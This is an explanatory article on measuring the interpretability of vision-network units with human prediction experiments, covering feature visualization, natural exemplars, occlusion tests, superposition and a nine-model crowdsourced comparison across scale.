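# Measuring interpretability by asking people to predict the behaviour of network units, and whether the scores depend on dataset or model size

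## Units, activations and why people are asked to predict them

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of machine-learning systems in terms people can understand. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies what the individual parts of a trained neural network respond to. Researchers can produce pictures and descriptions for almost any part, but these do not necessarily help anyone understand it, and researchers have often judged by eye whether they do.

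Researchers can instead show people example inputs that activate one part of the network, give them new inputs, and count how often people correctly predict the response. The share of correct answers is a score for that part, and the average over many parts is a score for the network. Researchers can use these scores to compare networks and to check whether networks have become easier to understand as they have grown and their training sets have gone from a million images to hundreds of millions.

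### One channel, one image

GoogLeNet, also known as Inception V1, is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Much of the early work on interpreting image networks used it. It consists mostly of convolutional layers, each with many small filters. A filter slides across the layer's input, and at every position it multiplies the numbers it covers by its weights and adds up the results. Each filter therefore turns an image into a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present and low values elsewhere.

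A unit is one element of a network whose response can be measured, usually a channel in convolutional networks and a single neuron in others. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, so these have to be combined into one. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues resized each photograph, cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels, ran it through GoogLeNet and averaged the channel's values over all positions. If the grid had four cells with the values 0, 1, 3 and 0, the activation would be 1. A grid of four 1s would give the same activation, so you can't tell from the average whether the channel responded in one spot or everywhere.

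The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set can be ranked separately for each channel, from the image that activates it least to the one that activates it most.

The simplest way to learn what drives a unit is to look at the images at the two ends of that ranking. These dataset images, which activate the unit very strongly or very weakly, are its natural exemplars. They can leave it unclear which feature the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) illustrate this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* with a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top photographs would mostly show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky.

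Feature visualization is meant to get around this by building an image from scratch. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. On its own, it tends to produce high-frequency patterns that activate the unit but don't look like anything recognizable, so researchers add constraints that push the image towards looking more natural. Borowski and colleagues suspected that the results depend as much on art and engineering as on science.

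The method can still correct a wrong first impression. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a GoogLeNet unit whose synthetic image looks like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The natural exemplars were consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

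### Units that respond to several things

Another unit that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated things is polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes explicit in its definition that the things must be unrelated. A unit that responds to balls of every sort is not polysemantic, because the varied images all share one idea.

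The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out on very small networks. Call a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or a left-facing curve, a feature. Suppose a layer has *n* units, so that its activations for one image form a list of *n* numbers. Each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ, also a list of *n* numbers, and the layer's activations are the sum

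*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

where *x*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. With no more features than units, every feature could have a unit to itself. With more features than units, some units must serve several features, by the pigeonhole principle, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) puts it.

Only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to each other in a space of *n* dimensions, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored in almost perpendicular directions interfere, so one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important and dropped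 the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition may account for only some of the polysemantic units in real networks.

If features are directions, one can search for them after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations using only a few of many learned directions. Each direction is a weighted combination of units meant to stand for a single feature. For a layer with 768 numbers, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with 7,680 directions, of which 38 could be active at a time.

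### Why looking is not enough

People are good at finding something nine pictures have in common, but nothing in the exercise can show them that they have picked the wrong thing. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field's evaluations rested largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the appeal of visualizations, combined with too few quantified tests and too few checks on human users, had already produced misleading results in research on single neurons.

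There are specific reasons to distrust the impression that a unit is interpretable. Authors choose which units to print. A unit's strongest exemplars can also make it seem to respond to one thing more consistently than it does. Elhage and colleagues found toy units whose largest activations nearly all came from one main feature while their weaker activations came from a mixture, and they cite similar reports from language models. Some units may have no well-defined function, which methods built on top activations overlook, according to *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026). People's confidence in their own descriptions is also a poor guide. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features from six vision models and rate how sure they were. People were surest about DINOv2, but it came last when other trials tested whether they could point to where a feature was active.

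Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed several experiments that ordinary people could do. In one, a person sees two explanations and picks the better one, so the results only count people's impressions. In another, called forward simulation, the person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a classifier mistakes a certain husky for a wolf, the right answer is "wolf". The prediction can be wrong, and researchers can check it against the model's actual output.

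Hase and Bansal (2020) noted in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that researchers had run forward simulation in many forms, and that some explanations reveal the answer. LIME, a popular method for explaining individual decisions, displays a predicted probability that shows the likely output. So researchers have to test people on cases where the explanation doesn't already reveal the output.

What people have to simulate also matters. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 participants work out the outputs of whole models by hand: decision trees, logistic regressions and a neural network with three hidden nodes. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, and people failed at the largest neural-network calculations. GoogLeNet has 6.8 million parameters, too many for anyone to simulate by hand, but a person might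 still learn to recognise what drives one of its units. Borowski and colleagues, who believed they were the first to test predictions of activations inside a network, applied forward simulation to single units instead of the final output.

### One trial

Suppose the unit is a channel that responds to feathers. The participant sees 18 reference images, which serve as the explanation of the unit. Nine on one side of the screen activate the unit strongly, such as a parrot, an owl and a feathered hat. Nine on the other side activate it least, perhaps dashboards and dinner plates. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one of a goose and one of a bus. One activates the unit strongly and the other very weakly. The participant tries to pick the strong one by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records confidence. A coloured frame then shows whether the choice was right.

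The task is a forced choice between two options, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Participants don't need to understand neural networks or be able to name the feature. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program", and asked which query image would be another favourite.

Zimmermann and colleagues prepared 20 trials for each unit. They took the 180 images with the highest activations as candidates for reference images and the next 20 as query images. They then sorted the 180 into nine groups by activation and gave each trial one image from every group, so that no trial had systematically stronger references than another. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. The query images are new to the participant, but they come from the same 200 images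 at one end of the ranking as the references, which is less than 0.02% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. A correct answer is therefore evidence that someone can recognise what activates the unit most strongly, but not that they could predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

If 30 people answer trials on a unit and 24 are right, the unit's human interpretability score is 80%. If all 30 were guessing, 15 would be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, or nine percentage points. A single unit that scores 60% is therefore hard to distinguish from one that nobody understands. The average over many units of a model is much less noisy, and researchers use it to compare models.

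### Should larger models score higher?

Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesized that larger datasets and models make units easier to interpret, and gave two arguments for this. The first is about data. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared models and people image by image and found that models trained on very large datasets came closer to the human pattern of successes and errors. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that this may be because the models rely on the same features as people, in which case people should find their units easier to understand.

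Both steps are open to doubt. The convergence was partial, because models came close to human consistency on sketches but a large gap remained on 12 of the 17 datasets. And even a model that used only human-like features could spread each one across many units, which would leave the individual units as confusing as before.

The other argument is that a larger model has more units, so it can give more features a unit of their own and has less need for superposition. Elhage and colleagues had a similar hope, and their preferred working definition of a feature was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

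This would raise scores only if the number of units grew faster than the number of features the model stores, and a bigger model trained on more data may store more features. The sparsity of the features also matters. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a network had 40 neurons and 100 features throughout, and only the sparsity varied. Every neuron was dedicated to one feature when the features were dense, but highly polysemantic when they were very sparse. Large datasets contain many rare things, and superposition is useful to a network when features are rare.

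Both arguments conflict with the expectation that stronger models learn features people cannot recognise. An early version of this view comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, and was summarised with his approval by Evan Hubinger (2019) in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. On this account, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Better models have crisper concepts, and Olah's example was that Inception V1 is more interpretable than its predecessor AlexNet. Around human-level performance, interpretability starts to fall as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien". Olah added in a comment that he expected such abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who internalised them, and to take more and more effort to understand.

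That was a conjecture drawn from experience with a few image classifiers. Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later and thought the evidence was weak, because nobody could reason confidently about a network's concepts without knowing how the network constructs them. Colin and colleagues have since revived the idea as one possible explanation for their own results, in which large pretrained models scored below a conventionally trained model of the same size. They suggest that part of these models' performance may come from "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people.

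Scores should rise with scale if the arguments from data and size are right, and rise and then fall if Olah's curve is right. Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models and found that scores were roughly flat. This result alone does not refute any of the three arguments, because a gain from reduced superposition could cancel a loss from stranger features. Tests on learned directions can help separate these two effects, because if an SAE succeeds in undoing superposition, any remaining difference between models must come from the features themselves.

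## Laboratory tests on a single network

Borowski and colleagues tested only GoogLeNet, so their results can't show whether dataset or model size matters. Later comparisons of many models reused their task, so the factors that helped or hindered people on GoogLeNet affect how to interpret the later scores.

### Photographs against synthetic images

They wanted to measure how much feature visualizations help people. They included natural exemplars only as a simple baseline that a purpose-built method should beat.

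GoogLeNet has nine blocks called Inception modules, and each one sends its input through four parallel branches with filters of different sizes. For their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues drew one channel at random from every branch of every module, 36 in total. They added nine channels that looked especially easy to interpret. They chose two of these themselves and took the other seven from an overview that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published with their visualizations.

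Ten people who already knew convolutional networks took part. Each sat in a darkened room with their chin on a rest, 60 cm from the screen, and worked through the 45 channels under three conditions. They saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs in one condition, the same number of synthetic images in another, and no reference images in the third. The query images were photographs in all three conditions, and there was no time limit.

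The photographs came from the two ends of the ranking of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Borowski and colleagues meant to use 200 images from each end and to show different participants different ones, so that no result would depend on a single picture. They later found that, because of a coding error, the experiments had used only 110 images from each end, and the strongly activating query had always come from ranks 91 to 110. This probably matters little, since rank 110 is still within the top 0.25%.

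Without references, people were close to chance. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images (± 4 percentage points, two standard errors) and 92% with natural exemplars (± 2). When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural exemplars and much more often gave the highest confidence rating. The ten participants seem to have been paying attention, since they missed only two of the 180 trials in which the answer was obvious because one query was a copy of a reference image.

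People were more accurate with natural exemplars (photographs) than with synthetic images in most layers and in all four types of branch, but not for every channel. For one channel in the sixth module, nine of ten people were right with photographs and four with synthetic images. For one in the last module, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one of them.

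Borowski and colleagues found that the easy channels seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, such as round versus angular things. The hard ones had very varied reference images, a common element that matched no familiar concept, or clues that supported both answers. In one trial, the strongly activating query was a frog. The strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and limb-like shapes, so both sets fit a frog. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right image, and could not say how they had done it.

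### How much the references matter

In interviews after the first experiment, a few participants said the weakly activating images had been crucial, because if one query image clearly resembled them, the other had to be the answer. This led to a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, and 80 channels. The experiment varied the number of reference images (one or nine of each kind) and whether people saw weakly activating images.

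When the only reference was a single strongly activating image, people were right in 73% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they were right in 91% and 72%, gains of 18 and 8 points. Adding more strongly activating images and adding weakly activating ones both tended to help, and both helped more with photographs. The first experiment had also used nine of each. Accuracy with photographs was nearly the same in the two experiments (92% and 91%), but accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. Only 20 of the second experiment's 80 channels had also appeared in the first, which may explain part of the drop, and the 82% figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests.

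The gain from weakly activating images may not come from understanding the unit, because someone can rule out a query that looks like the weak images without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues later tested this shortcut with a control experiment.

Expertise made no significant difference (*p* = 0.44). With 10 experts and 13 lay people, a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed, but the result encouraged researchers to move the task from the laboratory to crowdsourcing websites.

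Borowski and colleagues also used the first experiment to test whether published visualizations make the method look better than it is because authors choose the best ones. People did slightly better on the nine hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference was not significant for photographs (*p* = 0.59) or synthetic images (*p* = 0.18) alone, only when the two kinds of reference images were pooled (*p* = 0.035). Hand-picking may well have a small effect, but nine channels and ten people are too few to measure it.

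People's impressions of the synthetic images varied much more than their scores. Before the experiments, participants rated how intuitively the synthetic images for three channels explained the natural images, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings ranged widely and averaged near neutral, even though all three channels came from the published overview of interpretable channels. Some participants called the synthetic images exhausting.

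### Why the result is an upper bound

Borowski and colleagues made every design choice to help people do as well as possible, because they wanted to approximate an upper bound on how useful the reference images can be. The queries came from opposite extremes of the ranking, people had up to 18 reference images and unlimited time, and feedback after each trial let them improve their strategies. Several lay participants said the feedback had helped. If people cannot tell the extremes apart under these conditions, they are unlikely to distinguish two ordinary photographs that activate the unit to similar degrees.

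Borowski and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for less extreme queries, which later experiments tried. Their bound could also be exceeded. For example, they used the same visualization settings for every layer, and settings tuned to each layer might have produced more helpful images.

According to the study's project page, a participant only has to decide which of the two central images looks more like the strongly activating ones. A person can do that by noticing either the unit's feature or something else that tends to accompany it.

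### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The queries were photographs, so one can object that photographs were bound to work better as references. A person has to interpret the strange colours and textures of a synthetic image before comparing it with a photograph of a goose or a bus, but can compare two photographs directly.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how units behave on natural inputs, so the tests should use natural inputs. Second, advocates of feature visualization often argue that the method can show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because it is not restricted to natural images. If so, the extra precision should have helped people with the photographs too, and it didn't.

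These replies justify the comparison as a practical test, since someone who wants to know which photographs will activate a channel should look at other photographs first. They don't explain why photographs worked better. Photographs may reveal the unit's feature better, or they may make it easier to match whole scenes. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a person who thinks it responds to dogs will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bus.

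Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, with 260 crowd workers and the nine channels from one type of branch. The workers were right in 84% of trials with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Both scores were lower than in the laboratory, but the difference between them was about twice as large. This confirms that photographs help more in the matching task, but the replication also used natural queries, so it does not answer the objection.

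### Covering part of a photograph

The study's main experiment used a different task, prompted by comments from reviewers and audiences on the earlier work. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what correlates with the cause. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, a synthetic image might show just the eye, without the face around it in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that anyone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when it is removed.

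They started with a photograph that activates a channel very strongly and covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They tried the square in every possible position and recorded the channel's activation each time. The two query images were the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both side by side, along with nine strongly activating reference images but no weakly activating ones, and had to say which version the "machine" would favour.

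This is a harder test of understanding than matching because both queries are versions of the same photograph, so overall resemblance to the references doesn't help. In the dog example, both versions show a dog, and the participant has to know whether the activation depends on the eyes or on the rest of the animal. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed an even harder test, in which people work out for themselves what to change in an input to get a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified this to a choice between two changes so that they could run it with many people.

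They tested 18 channels, two from each Inception module, all of them from the earlier laboratory experiment. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and each worker saw only one type of reference:

- synthetic images,
- natural exemplars,
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four synthetic images,
- natural exemplars blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the channel,
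- no references.

Workers had to get a full set of practice trials right before they could start. Their answers counted only if they passed five checks the researchers had set in advance, including checks on how long they took and how accurately they answered obvious trials.

People were right in 60% of trials without references, 67% with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of reference. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the test could have missed a difference of a point or two between natural and synthetic references, but it would almost certainly have detected a gap as wide as the one in the matching task.

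The 60% is higher than chance because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored simple rules that ignore the channel. One rule chose the version in which the main object was less covered. Another chose the version whose hidden pixels varied less, on the assumption that plain areas such as sky rarely matter. Both rules were correct 63% of the time. People who saw nine reference images scored about four points higher.

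Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The two first authors, who knew exactly how the task worked, answered every trial and did only 1 to 6% better than the crowd workers. Workers also took longer when they had references, and agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict.

The task itself may explain part of the difficulty. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye or a feather, and for some photographs the best and worst positions gave similar activations. People tended to be more accurate when the two activations were further apart. Accuracy also varied greatly between channels. One in the eighth module, which seemed to respond to something yellow and black, was fairly easy, while for most channels people scored close to or just above chance.

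Natural exemplars helped people much less in the occlusion task than in the matching task. They raised accuracy from about 50% to 92% in the matching task, which is most of the way to a perfect score, but only from 60% to about 67% in the occlusion task, roughly a sixth of the way. Photographs also lost their advantage over synthetic images. In the matching task, people probably learned from the references what kind of picture a channel responds to, which photographs show very well. But neither kind of reference seems to have helped people much in working out which part of the picture the channel depends on. People could score high on the matching task and still have a wrong idea of what a unit detects.

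### The same test with better synthetic images

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and the visualization method that both studies used works poorly on deeper networks, where it tends to produce noise. The poor results for synthetic images could therefore come from a flaw in that one method. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a replacement, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* and tested it with human participants, using a version of the occlusion test.

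Any image can be broken down into waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues found that the older method produced images for a deep network with far more fine detail than photographs contain. MACO prevents this by fixing every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimising only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimisation can still change what an image appears to show.

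Of 191 people recruited online, 17 scored significantly below chance and were excluded, leaving 174. Participants saw synthetic images from the older method, MACO images, MACO images with the unimportant regions masked, or no reference images. Each person answered 57 trials, which covered 19 object classes, such as peacocks, broccoli and cowboy boots, in three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT, a vision transformer. The units tested were the networks' output units, one per class, rather than channels in intermediate layers.

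In a pilot by Fel and colleagues with 42 people, those who saw no references still got 83% right. The square that mattered less often landed on the background, and people could guess that covering a peacock, for example, matters more than covering the lawn. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object in the photograph or onto a different part of the same object.

MACO images helped. Compared with no references, they raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.92 for plain images and 0.69 for masked ones. An increase of 0.92 would take someone from 50% correct to about 72%. The advantage over the older method was 0.66 for plain MACO images and 0.43 for masked ones, and the older method was not significantly better than no references. So synthetic images can help people predict the effect of an occlusion, at least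 for output units.

However, the study left out natural exemplars, so it can't show that MACO images are better than photographs. Output units are also the easiest case for any visualization, because each one stands for a named class, and anyone who recognises a peacock in the picture knows the answer. A channel in the middle of a network may respond to something that has no name. *VITAL* (2025), which proposes another way to make feature visualizations more understandable, likewise surveyed people about the effects of occlusions.

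People found ViT harder to predict than the two convolutional networks, ResNet50 (by 0.49) and VGG16 (by 0.35), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fel and colleagues took this as a sign that feature visualizations work less well as networks grow. But the three networks differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

### When a feature visualization misleads

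All of these experiments measured how much the images help people. But an image can be clear and convincing and still be wrong about the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test images. They then changed visualizations in this way for GoogLeNet.

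Their trick relies on the fact that the images that arise during optimisation never look much like photographs. Take two units in the last layer, one for feathers with activation *F* and one for donuts with activation *D*. Train a small classifier whose output *E* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the optimisation process. Then add a new unit with the activation

max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

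where *k* is a number at least as large as any activation of the two units. Suppose *k* is 100, *D* is 3 and *F* is 8. For a photograph *E* is 1, so the first term is 0, the second is 8, and the new unit copies the feather unit. During optimisation *E* is 0, so the first term is 3, the second is 0, and the new unit copies the donut unit. Anyone who inspects it with feature visualization sees a donut, while on photographs it responds to feathers and ignores donuts.

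Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualization show any picture they liked, including the Mona Lisa. In a ResNet-50 they got a similar effect without a classifier, by adding units that stay inactive on natural images and activate only at the much higher activations that optimisation reaches. All 512 visualizations in one layer then looked nearly the same, and accuracy did not change. This method relies on synthetic images activating units much more strongly than natural images do. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, they activated the channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did.

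Few people will encounter a sabotaged network, so it matters more whether something similar happens in ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in an unmodified GoogLeNet, using the last layer because the class each unit should respond to is known there. A good synthetic image for the "cat" unit should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored about 0, meaning they were no more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of an unrelated class were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

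They suggest this may explain why people do better with photographs. That is plausible, but they ran the check on ten randomly chosen classes and on output units, while Borowski and colleagues' participants judged channels inside the network. Nobody has shown that synthetic images are least helpful to people on the channels with the most unusual processing.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose you know which images activate a unit least and most, and that their activations are 0 and 1. If you predict 0.5 for every other image, your error will never exceed 0.5. No way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error if all you know about the unit is that it belongs to a neural network.

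The proof compares two possible units along a straight line from the least activating input to the most activating one. One unit's activation stays at 0 until the halfway point and then climbs to 1, while the other's climbs to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Their visualizations can be identical, yet their activations at the halfway point are 0 and 1, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Nor can visualizations guarantee a correct answer to the simpler question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Of the kinds of function considered, only constant functions and straight lines with a single input could be predicted reliably from their extremes.

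Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with the 82% that people achieved with synthetic images, because it concerns guarantees and people can still guess well on particular units. Borowski and colleagues also asked an easier question, since both of their queries came from the extremes and the two imaginary units differ in the middle. The experiment is better evidence about the channels that training actually produces, and in those channels the extremes are usually informative about other extremes. But the theorem shows that such a score doesn't guarantee that people can predict a unit's behaviour between the extremes. Whether ordinary training tends to produce well-behaved units is an open question.

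A short list of the photographs that most activate a unit also doesn't determine how the unit behaves on other images, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a version of their silent units could make the top photographs misleading too. Photographs do pass the layer-by-layer check, since the network processes them like any other photographs. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualization to generate ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and combining it with other methods, including dataset images.

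The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and they tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet. They started the optimisation from strongly activating photographs, measured how sharply its path bent, and compared this with human interpretability scores from the later comparison of nine models. Units with straighter paths tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between bending and score, *p* = 0.001). The correlation was strongest over the first few steps and weaker over all 512, and they describe the evidence as preliminary.

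## Nine vision models compared by crowd workers

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the laboratory matching task on GoogLeNet and eight other image classifiers, with more than 1,900 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They found no sign that units get easier to understand as models or training sets grow. The experiment is good evidence that scale doesn't make units much easier to understand, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference at all.

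### The models

Zimmermann and colleagues picked models that varied in number of parameters (the weights a network adjusts during training), architecture, amount of training data, and whether the training included adversarial examples. The table follows their order, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Model | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | convolutional, 6.8 million parameters | ImageNet |
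| DenseNet-201 | convolutional, very deep | ImageNet |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | ImageNet |
| Robust ResNet-50 | same as ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with adversarial examples |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 400 million image-text pairs |
| WideResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with wider layers | ImageNet |
| ViT-B/32 | vision transformer | ImageNet |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | vision transformer | 400 million image-text pairs |
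| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional, 89 million parameters | ImageNet |

The largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 fall in between, with about 26 million and 69 million. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes how they relate to one another, instead of sliding filters over the image. ConvNeXt is a later convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers.

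The two CLIP models were trained on LAION, a set of captioned web images about 300 times the size of ImageNet. They learned to match each image with its caption, while the other models learned to assign each image to one of ImageNet's classes.

Adversarial examples are images with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer. A robust model has been trained on such images to resist them. Zimmermann and colleagues included a robust model because earlier work had found that such models produce better feature visualizations.

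### Which units, and who judged them

GoogLeNet alone has about 7,000 units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that scoring all of them would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They tested 84 randomly chosen units per model instead.

They drew a layer at random, with every eligible layer equally likely, and then drew a unit from it. Drawing from the full list of units would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units in convolutional networks. With this method, a channel in a layer of 64 was eight times as likely to be selected as a channel in a layer of 512, so a model's score is closer to an average over its layers than over its units.

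Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from different layers in different models. In most convolutional networks, they used the convolution layers, the normalization layers (which rescale activations) and the outputs of blocks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. They left out the very first convolution layers because people can inspect those filters directly. In GoogLeNet they used only the last layers of each Inception module, as the laboratory study had done, and in the vision transformers only the feedforward layers, which process each image patch separately.

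Each worker did at least five practice trials, 40 real trials on 40 different units, and five very easy trials that served as attention checks. For each model and each type of reference image, 63 workers passed the quality checks. They gave 63 × 40 = 2,520 answers, or 30 for each of the 84 units. Zimmermann and colleagues used ten of the 20 trials prepared for each unit, and three workers answered each trial.

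Only experienced workers could take part: they needed at least 2,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of 99% or more, and a location in one of six English-speaking countries. Zimmermann and colleagues then rejected anyone who

- needed too many attempts to get the practice trials right,
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- missed more than one of the five attention checks,
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500,
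- chose the image in the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials.

The researchers collected 133,310 trials, including those for a separate experiment with harder query images, and kept 76,000. Of the 57,310 rejected trials, 10,570 failed only because a technical fault had let some workers take part more than once. The other rejected trials make up about a third of all the data, so the scores come from fairly careful workers.

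None of the checks depended on whether a worker answered the real trials correctly, so the filtering should not have favoured one model over another. The experiment cost about $12,000, nearly all of it paid to workers at a target rate of $15 an hour.

### Making synthetic images for each model

Workers saw either natural exemplars or synthetic images as references. To find the natural exemplars, the researchers only had to run ImageNet through each network once and rank the results. Making the synthetic images comparable across models was harder, because other researchers had tuned the usual procedure on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the GoogLeNet settings worked poorly on other models, and that the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer. Using the GoogLeNet settings everywhere would have disadvantaged the other eight models.

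The two most important settings were the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the term that rewards differences between a unit's images. Optimisation ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped once the gradient, which measures how much a small change to the pixels would raise the activation, was no longer shrinking. To make each unit's nine synthetic images as varied as possible, the researchers searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

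This took about 12 hours on 25 graphics processors for most models and about a day for ConvNeXt. The procedure removes an obvious bias, though the first authors judged by eye which settings looked best while developing it.

The two vision transformers had no synthetic condition because the standard method gave incoherent images for them. A published alternative produced images that looked intelligible, but only when one of its steps added large amounts of noise, which in effect turned the optimisation into a random search. The comparison therefore covers nine models with natural exemplars and seven with synthetic images.

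### How precise the scores are

If people would be right about a unit with probability *p* in the long run, the standard error of its score over 30 answers, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/30).

With 30 answers, the standard error for a unit whose true accuracy is 80% is about 0.07, so the unit can easily be measured at 73% or 87%. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 answers because that keeps the standard error below 0.1, the level they were willing to accept, even for a unit at chance.

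The true error for a single unit is probably somewhat larger than 0.07, because the formula treats the 30 answers as independent. Three people answered each of the ten trials, so one confusing pair of query images affects three answers.

A model's score is the average over its 84 units. In a pilot study, the standard deviation of scores among units in the same model was 0.15. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.15/√84, or about 0.016, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly three percentage points either way. For the difference between two models, the standard error is about 0.023 and the interval is about 4.5 points either way. Different groups of workers judged different models, which adds a little more noise.

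Most of the error in a model's score comes from having only 84 units. If Zimmermann and colleagues had collected the same 2,520 answers from 2,520 units, one per unit, the standard error would have been √(0.8 × 0.2/2,520), or 0.008, about half as large. Colin and colleagues later confirmed in a pilot that adding features makes a model's score more stable than adding repetitions. But Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted scores for individual units, and one answer gives almost no information about a unit.

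### Why ten percentage points

Before the main experiment, the researchers worked out how many units they would need. The first authors and other members of their laboratory answered trials on GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50, and the two models' scores differed by 10 points on average. The standard deviation was 15 points, so the difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology. The researchers decided that a difference of at least 10 points would be practically relevant.

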